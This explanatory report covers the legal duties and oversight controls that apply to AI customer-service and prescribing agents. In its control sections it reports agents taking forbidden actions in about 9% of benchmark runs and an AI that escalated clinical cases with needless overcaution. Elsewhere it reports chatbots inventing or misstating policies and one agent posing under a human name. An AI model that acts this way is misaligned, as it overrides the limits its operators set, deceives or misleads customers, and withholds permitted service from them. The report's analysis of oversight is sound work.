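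Case reports are more useful for designing tests. The retailer could tell its agent about a fault that isn't in its help pages and see whether the agent invents a policy. Before cutting staff, it could check whether employees are getting fewer calls, which the Commonwealth Bank did not do properly.

Published success rates have the opposite bias from news reports. In *What Is a Good AI Resolution Rate?*, the vendor My AskAI collected 250 published figures from about 55 competitors. The company cautions that vendors publish their wins rather than their average customer's results, and that differing definitions are the biggest reason the rates vary so much.

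## Court rulings and legal duties

A company can be liable for what its customer-facing agent tells a customer, even if no employee saw the answer. In the best-known case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had misstated the refund policy. Few laws require an employee to approve what an ordinary customer-service agent does. New rules in Spain and California, which mostly cover large firms, instead require companies to transfer customers to a person on request.

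### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel.

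Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. The airline would not pay. In February 2023, one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and an employee had put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed applying for it after travel, and the call did not correct the chatbot's mistake.

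Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers paraphrased this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there.

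Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. He found all of them more likely than not:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
- The chatbot's answer was misleading.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It couldn't say why customers should trust its bereavement page over its chatbot, or why they should check one part of the website against another.
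- Moffatt relied on the answer, and this was reasonable.
- Relying on it cost Moffatt money, because they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

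### How far the ruling reaches

The decision doesn't bind any court. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, and Business Law Today notes that its ruling is not a court decision. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

The chatbot may have been such a tool. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT was released. The type of tool probably matters little to liability for wrong answers, because Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

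Air Canada relied on contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether those terms would have protected it. A company that submitted a clear disclaimer might do better, although consumer law may limit what liability a disclaimer can exclude.

Negligence depends on reasonable care, so the ruling doesn't make companies liable for every mistake. A retailer that had tested its agent, read a sample of conversations and corrected known faults could argue it had been careful. Records of that work could help in a dispute even where no law requires them. They would help much less if they showed the retailer had known about a fault for months and left the agent running.

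Careful testing is a defence to some claims but not all. If a retailer's AI agent refuses a refund that the law guarantees, the retailer still owes the money, however well it tested the agent. *Moffatt* concerned a chatbot's answer, not an action such as sending a refund to the wrong person. A higher court's ruling on a language-model agent that considered evidence of how the company tested it would be a better guide than *Moffatt* to what reasonable care requires.

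The loss of $650.88 was small, but a faulty instruction can affect many customers. If 1,000 passengers had received the same answer and each had lost that amount, the total would have been about $651,000. Most would probably never have brought a claim.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop such a system or put it into service under their own name, must design it so that people can monitor, override and stop it. Deployers, the companies that use it, must assign competent people to do so. The Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each output.

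These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before most were due to start. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

Most customer-service agents fall outside the high-risk category. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of stand-alone high-risk fields. Classification depends on the decision the system makes, so a bank's agent that assesses whether a customer is creditworthy would be high-risk, but one that only explains how to replace a lost card would not.

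An agent built into a product, such as a voice assistant in a lift or a machine, is also unlikely to be high-risk for that reason alone. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system intended solely for user assistance, convenience or service efficiency does not perform a safety function.

The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious, is more relevant to customer service. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave some existing systems until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that this delay did not extend to systems that interact directly with people.

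The provider must design the system to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A small shop that buys a ready-made agent can therefore expect the notice to be built in, while a retailer that develops its own has to add it. The rule addresses cases like Cursor's "Sam", which answered support emails under a human name. But it doesn't give customers a right to reach a person, even when they know the reply came from AI.

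### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The company can therefore wait until after the decision to involve an employee, and do so only for customers who object.

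The rule probably doesn't cover the refusal of a $40 refund, because the effect on the customer is too small. It is much more likely to cover an agent that closes someone's bank account or turns down a loan. A company can avoid the restriction by having an employee decide, but the decision may still count as "solely" automated if the employee spends six seconds on each case and always accepts the agent's recommendation.

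### Rights to reach a person

Gartner's survey found that most customers want the option of a human agent, and some lawmakers have now made it a legal right. Spain's *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), the more demanding of the two new laws, bans companies from using answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point. On average, 95% of those requests must reach a person within three minutes. A customer dissatisfied with that employee can ask for a supervisor.

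Spain's customer service law, Ley 10/2025, puts the burden of proof on the company and requires it to have an outside auditor check its service figures. The law applies whether the company runs its own customer service or outsources it, so buying an agent from a vendor doesn't transfer these duties. It took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*.

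California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment no more than one business day away, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that businesses must also disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot. The law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Legislation End of Session Check In* adds that they have to offer the human option only during regular business hours.

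Public prosecutors enforce the law. PYMNTS reports a maximum fine of $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy's bill summary, *AB 1609*, puts it at $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers could not sue under the version that CalChamber (2026), a business group, opposed in April.

CalChamber argued that time limits would rush employees and cause mistakes. Allowing businesses to offer an appointment reduces that pressure, but it also lets them comply when nobody is free to help immediately. The Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both sides therefore had a stake in how many people call centres employ.

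Other US measures are still proposals. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require companies to disclose their use of AI and, if customers ask, transfer them immediately to a person in the United States, according to congress.wiki's page on the bill. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it in July 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. As late as August 2026, Elliott contrasted new state laws with the lack of action in Washington in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026). New York City has proposed rules that would require a simple way to reach a person, according to Davy's *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (2026).

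All of these measures concern the handoff, and none requires an employee to approve an agent's refunds.

### Which duties depend on firm size

| Rule | What it requires | Firms covered | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Reasonable care that answers are accurate | Any size | Already applies |
| AI Act, disclosure | Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any size | Since 2 August 2026 |
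| AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight | Any size, with some relief for smaller firms | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant automated decisions, often with human review on request | Any size | Already applies |
| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | A person on request, usually within three minutes | Basic services of any size; other large firms | Comply by 28 December 2026 |
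| California's AB 1609 | A good-faith effort to provide a person within 15 minutes, or an appointment | Revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2027 |

Spain counts a firm as large if it has at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets. Any one of these is enough (Monlex, 2026), and a subsidiary counts as large if its group does. A business with 30 employees and €60 million in turnover is therefore covered in Spain, but would be far below California's threshold.

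Spain's customer-service rules apply to firms of any size in water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecommunications and finance, although telecommunications and financial firms follow their own sector's rules first. Smaller firms in the basic services can apply to audit their service every two years instead of annually if their query volume justifies it, but they have no general exemption from the three-minute rule.

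That rule is harder for a small firm to meet. Suppose an electricity seller gets two calls an hour, at random times, from customers asking for a person, and each call takes about ten minutes. In a standard queueing model, a single employee would leave 27% of those customers waiting more than three minutes. To meet the rule, the seller would need two employees, each busy about a sixth of the time. A seller with 200 such calls an hour would need about 39, each busy 85% of the time. The larger seller has 100 times as many calls but needs only about 20 times as many staff. The small seller's employees can do other work between calls, but they have to be ready to drop it.

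Smaller Spanish firms outside the basic services cannot rely on a chatbot alone, because they remain subject to the country's general consumer law. According to the preamble to Ley 10/2025, that law already requires companies that handle customer service by phone or electronically to provide direct personal attention. It does not set the same three-minute target.

The EU's relief for small firms mostly reduces paperwork. The AI Act already had several measures for small and medium-sized enterprises, such as simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus extends relief to somewhat larger companies. It also softens a duty on firms of every size, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Parliament and Council justified this change partly by citing the burden on smaller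 enterprises.

Liability for misleading customers has no such threshold. In *Moffatt*, the duty of care came from the relationship between seller and consumer, which a shop with three employees also has. A larger company might have to do more to show reasonable care, since it can afford more testing, but the tribunal did not address this.

Laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, put separate duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting, on the companies that develop them. A retailer of any size doesn't take on those duties by buying a refund agent built on such a model. If the agent misleads a customer, the developer's compliance doesn't excuse the retailer, although the retailer may be able to recover some of the cost under its contract with the vendor. A company such as Anthropic, which develops frontier models and also uses Fin to answer its own customers, can have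 both kinds of duty.

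## Which forms of oversight the evidence supports

The best-supported controls are limits on what an agent can do and human approval of its most consequential actions, because either can stop a harmful action after the agent has made a mistake. Tests, monitoring and rollback are also worth having, but there is little evidence of how much they reduce failures. A firm can remove human review in stages as its agent builds a track record. A large firm can collect that record in days, but a small one may need more than a year, so a small firm is often better off continuing to approve the few most consequential actions.

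Singapore's government gives similar advice in its framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, which the digital ministry calls the first comprehensive guide of its kind (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to FutureCIO, the framework advises firms to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and to define checkpoints that need human approval. The framework is a guide to emerging practice and doesn't measure how well each control works.

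Few firms think they have reached this standard. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, published in January 2026, 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. The rest lacked mature versions of controls such as clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails, though many may have some of these controls.

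| Control | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the agent to low-risk or reversible actions | Wrong actions | Employees do the excluded work | Wrong answers still reach customers |
| Approval before release | Faults in a new version | Slower updates | Nobody can foresee every conversation |
| Approval of consequential actions | Costly wrong actions | Staff time, and a wait for the customer | Reviewers may approve without checking |
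| Checking live answers | Wrong answers and skipped procedures | Running the checks and reading the alerts | The checker also makes mistakes |
| Handoff | Unresolved requests | Employees have to be available | The agent may not recognise a case it should hand over |
| Logging | Faults that nobody can diagnose | Storing and protecting customer data | Logs prevent nothing unless someone uses them |
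| Rollback | A fault that keeps affecting customers | Keeping an earlier version in working order | It doesn't undo what the agent has already done |

### Limits on what the agent can do

The case for restricting an agent's tools needs little statistical evidence. An agent without a payment tool can't issue a refund, however badly it misreads a request. The software has to enforce the limit, because an agent can disobey a written instruction. In CRM-Agent-Bench, agents took a forbidden action in about 9% of runs on tasks whose rules prohibited something.

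A limit on each action isn't enough if a fault repeats. An agent that may refund up to $50 at a time could lose $50,000 in 1,000 mistaken refunds, so the retailer also needs a daily limit on total refunds. Whether an action is reversible can depend on when the mistake is found. An employee can correct a wrong delivery address before the parcel leaves but not afterwards, and money is hard to recover once a customer has it.

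Limits on what an agent can do also reduce the useful work it does. In another Deloitte survey, only 15% of leaders said they had scaled coordinated groups of agents, and many of those used them for low-risk work with low returns. Limits also don't prevent wrong answers, such as the one Air Canada's chatbot gave.

### Approval before release

Many large firms trust their tests but have no strict rule for acting on the results. *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026), published by Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, reports on a July survey of 700 engineers and technology leaders. All worked at firms with at least 1,000 employees that already had agents in at least a live trial. Of the respondents, 74% were confident that their tests would catch a failure serious enough to affect live use, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocks every bad release.

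An employee can read the test results and stop a release, so the gap doesn't prove that the other firms are overconfident. Among firms that move agent changes into live use, 30% applied a fixed standard automatically and 28% had a person apply the same checklist every time. The remaining 42% judged each change case by case or had no formal process. It is more worrying that confident firms were almost as likely to lack the strict gate as firms overall (about 80% versus 81%).

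There is little evidence that human approval of releases prevents failures. VentureBeat's June survey found customer-facing failures even at firms that required it. Harness found that firms with a given security control reported about as many incidents as firms without it. The controls may still help, because firms with more of them may run more agents or notice more incidents. Either could also explain Sinch's 81% rollback rate.

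A gradual release, which engineers call a canary deployment, depends less on predicting what will go wrong. The company sends a small share of customers to the new version and watches what happens. Only 26% of the firms in Harness's survey do this. If a retailer with 20,000 conversations a month sends 5% of them to the new version for three days, it gets about 100 conversations to read, and a new fault can reach only the customers in that group. With the same share and duration, a shop with 200 conversations a month would get about one.

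### Approval of consequential actions

The most direct data on approval come from medicine. In Utah, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, and a physician must authorise each renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and asked for more information about the others, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

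The approval step therefore delayed about 9% of renewals, and in roughly two-thirds of those the second physician thought the AI had been right. Both physicians had doubts about the remaining 3% of renewals. For a drug with serious side effects, holding those back may be worth some unnecessary delay. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The data don't show how many inappropriate renewals the physicians approved.

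### Checks on live answers

Software can check each answer for correctness before the customer sees it or soon afterwards. In CXBench, a language model that graded conversations agreed with an expert on 88% of runs. But even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

Suppose the refund agent gives a wrong answer in 1% of 10,000 conversations. A checker that catches 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones would flag 90 wrong answers and 495 correct ones, so only about 15% of its alerts would be real. It would still save a lot of work, because an employee who read 585 randomly chosen conversations would find about six wrong answers instead of 90.

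How well a checker works also depends on what it compares answers with. Requiring a help-page source for every policy statement might have stopped Cursor's invented login policy, but it would not catch an answer copied from an outdated page. Checking only the final result would miss cases that wrongly pass.

### Handoff

Doctronic's results also show that an AI can escalate cases unnecessarily. The AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases. When it escalated for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the other 31% overly cautious. If that rate held for all the declined cases, about 9% of requests went to a physician needlessly. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more, but that would probably also let through some patients who need a doctor.

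Fixed rules are a more dependable trigger for handing a case to a person than the agent's own confidence, which in Princeton's tests was only slightly higher when GPT-5.2 succeeded than when it failed. In Legion Health's similar pilot for psychiatric medication, signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy lead to an immediate handoff, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The AI still has to recognise those signs in what the patient writes, and a clinician has to be free to respond.

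### Logging and rollback

Rollback limits how many customers a fault reaches, but only after someone notices the fault. In Harness's survey, 76% of respondents believed they could disable or roll back a misbehaving agent in under 15 minutes, but 33% had an instant kill switch and 39% had automated rollback. Some firms may be able to act that quickly by other means, although Harness notes that redeploying code by hand usually takes longer.

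For many companies, slow detection will do more damage than slow rollback. A retailer with 20,000 conversations a month has about 28 an hour. A fault that affects one in ten conversations reaches about one customer in the first 15 minutes and 22 in the first eight hours. If the retailer learns of the fault from a complaint three days later, 200 customers have already been affected, and a kill switch spares very few more than a slower rollback would.

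Logs help with those 200. If the retailer records the agent's version, its instructions and every tool call, it can find the affected customers and repay them. Without logs, it may not find the cause. In Sinch's survey, being unable to find the cause of a failure was a common reason for withdrawing agents.

### Removing review in stages

Companies have options between requiring human approval permanently and never requiring it. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the New York company Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The details of the stages below come from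 ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Patients | What physicians do | Upper bound on the error rate if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards | 0.6% |
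| After that | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Depends on the sample |

For the last stage, ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample, while ABC News reports monthly reviews of a 10% sample.

The bounds in the table come from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for a record with no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

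(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A clean record over 100 patients is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, and one over 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. That rate might be fine for $40 refunds but not for dangerous drug reactions. The rule also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones, so a pilot on mild acne is weak evidence about other conditions.

Nolla's actual targets are 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. An AI could therefore advance after disagreeing with physicians in five of its first 100 cases, and its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. The first 100 patients also don't show how often serious adverse events would occur without physician review, because physicians can reject a dangerous prescription before the patient gets it. If the AI then treated 400 patients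 unsupervised with no serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate of such events would be 0.75%, not the 0.6% obtained by counting all 500 patients.

Whether an AI meets a target for agreement with physicians depends heavily on how the company counts agreement. Legion Health's AI needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 renewals before physicians stop approving each one. Doctronic's 91% would miss both Legion Health's target and Nolla's, but its 97%, which counts a second opinion, would meet Nolla's. Since physicians often disagree with one another, even a perfect AI might miss a strict target.

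A staged plan also lets a company or regulator wait for supporting evidence before each reduction in human review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review Doctronic's first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 after the fact. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner still authorised every request in November 2026. It also quotes Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that it isn't yet known how accurate such systems need to be in high-risk settings.

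Utah's draft law on clinical AI would not count checking only a sample, or checking after the output has reached the patient, as "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under that definition, Nolla's AI would operate without meaningful review from the 101st patient, which would require a special agreement with the state like the one it has now.

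### How long the evidence takes to collect

Under the rule of three, small firms need much longer than large ones to collect enough conversations. The table shows how long a retailer would take if employees reviewed every conversation and found no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed | At 20,000 a month | At 2,000 a month | At 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 4 hours | 2 days | 2 weeks |
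| 0.6% | 500 | 18 hours | 8 days | 2.5 months |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 days | 6 weeks | 15 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 6 weeks | 15 months | 12.5 years |

Reading 3,000 conversations at five minutes each takes either retailer 250 hours. For the large retailer, that averages about four seconds for each conversation it handles in a year. The small retailer has to read every conversation for 15 months. At $30 an hour, this would cost the small retailer $2.50 per conversation, more than the $2 saving in the earlier break-even example.

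Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the rate the retailer wants to rule out, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure. After one failure, the retailer would need about 4,700 conversations in total to reach the same conclusion.

A small firm may not need to rule out such a low rate, and could instead set a limit on failures per month. Two failures a month is a 1% rate for the small retailer and a 0.01% rate for the large one. Ruling out those rates takes 300 and 30,000 clean conversations respectively, which is about six weeks of conversations for each retailer. The small retailer can therefore put a limit on its total losses just as quickly by reading far fewer conversations, although each of its customers could face 100 times the risk.

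Firm size also affects how to sample conversations after launch. If both retailers read 10% of conversations, the large one reads 2,000 a month and would almost certainly see a fault that affects one customer in 100. The small one reads 20 and has an 18% chance of seeing it. A small firm should therefore decide how many conversations to read based on the fault it wants to find, rather than copy a large firm's percentage.

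### What small firms can do instead

When a firm lacks evidence that an agent is reliable, the simplest substitute is to narrow the agent's permissions. If one conversation in ten leads to a refund and an employee needs two minutes to approve it, approvals would take about 67 hours a month at a retailer with 20,000 monthly conversations, which is a strong reason to automate them. At a retailer with 200, they would take 40 minutes, so it can let the agent look up orders and prepare refunds, and have an employee approve every payment indefinitely.

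Wrong answers are harder for a small firm to control, because it can't approve every message without losing most of the benefit of using an agent. Its vendor could help by having people grade conversations pooled from many firms. For example, fifteen shops that use the same agent and have 200 conversations each a month would together supply 3,000. The grades would show how well the parts the shops share work, such as the language model and the refund tool. They wouldn't show whether the agent handles one shop's unusual returns policy correctly, so each shop would still have to test the agent on its own rules.

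A vendor's figures are more useful if they specify the agent's version, the number of conversations, what counted as a failure and who did the grading. A resolution rate alone isn't enough, because it can count customers who gave up as resolved cases. According to SmartCitiesWorld, Singapore's technology regulator is developing guidelines for testing agents. These could save small firms from designing their own tests.

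Outside audits can find problems that incident reports miss. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. But an outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

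Utah's contract with Nolla allows the company to share patient data with state-vetted auditors if it removes identifying details (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A shop with six employees can't commission such an audit, but a vendor can pay for one and share the results with all its customers. The audit would be more credible if the vendor couldn't choose which conversations the auditor reads.

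### Reviewers who miss errors

Human reviewers miss some errors, which makes approval a weaker safeguard and a clean review record weaker evidence of a low error rate. If reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/*n* when they catch every error, but about 3/(*ns*) when they catch only a share *s*. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, 500 clean cases rule out only error rates above 1%.

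Fintech News Singapore reports that Singapore's regulator warns of automation bias. This bias probably gets worse as agents improve, because an employee who has approved 1,000 correct refunds in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

Companies can measure how many errors their reviewers miss by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find, or by having two people review the same cases independently, as Nolla's physicians do at first. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds ten, with eight in common. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the errors that the first one found, so the ten are probably about two-thirds of the total, which suggests 15 errors in all. Together they found 14, so they missed about one. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for both to see.

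Workload is the easiest part of human review to fix. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft law would not count a review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case. A retailer could apply the same standard by having staff review fewer refunds more carefully, for instance only those above $100.

### Delay

Human review slows service when the customer has to wait for it, so companies should require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. An employee can read conversations afterwards without delaying anyone. Even when a refund needs approval, the agent can immediately confirm that it has received the request and tell the customer when to expect a decision.

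Reviewing the agents themselves can also become slow. Deloitte argues that banks that want to run thousands of agents will have to automate much of their risk assessment, or it will become the main bottleneck. That is a good reason to automate routine paperwork, such as checking that someone has approved an agent's permissions. It is a weaker reason to drop human approval of large payments, because that workload depends on the number of payments, not the number of agents.

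### Model updates

Strictly speaking, a review record applies only to the version that produced it. A new language model might handle most refunds better but misapply a rule that the old one followed. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes linking an AI system's authority to evidence from the setting where it works, and reducing or suspending that authority when the supporting conditions no longer hold. The proposal is untested and concerns clinical systems, but it would work for refunds too. After an update, the retailer could go back to requiring human approval for every refund until the new version had its own record.

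If employees have already reviewed 500 requests, the retailer can run the agent's new version on the same requests and read only those where its action or answer differs. This is quick, but it can miss faults that appear only in longer conversations, where the customer's next message depends on the agent's reply.

Frequent updates are a bigger problem for small firms. If a vendor changes the model every three months, a shop with 200 conversations a month gets at most 600 with each version, so even a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above 0.5%. A retailer with 20,000 a month gets 60,000 and could rule out rates above 0.005%. Before buying an agent, a small shop should ask whether the vendor gives notice of model changes, tests each new version on its customers' past conversations, and lets customers stay on the old version for a while.
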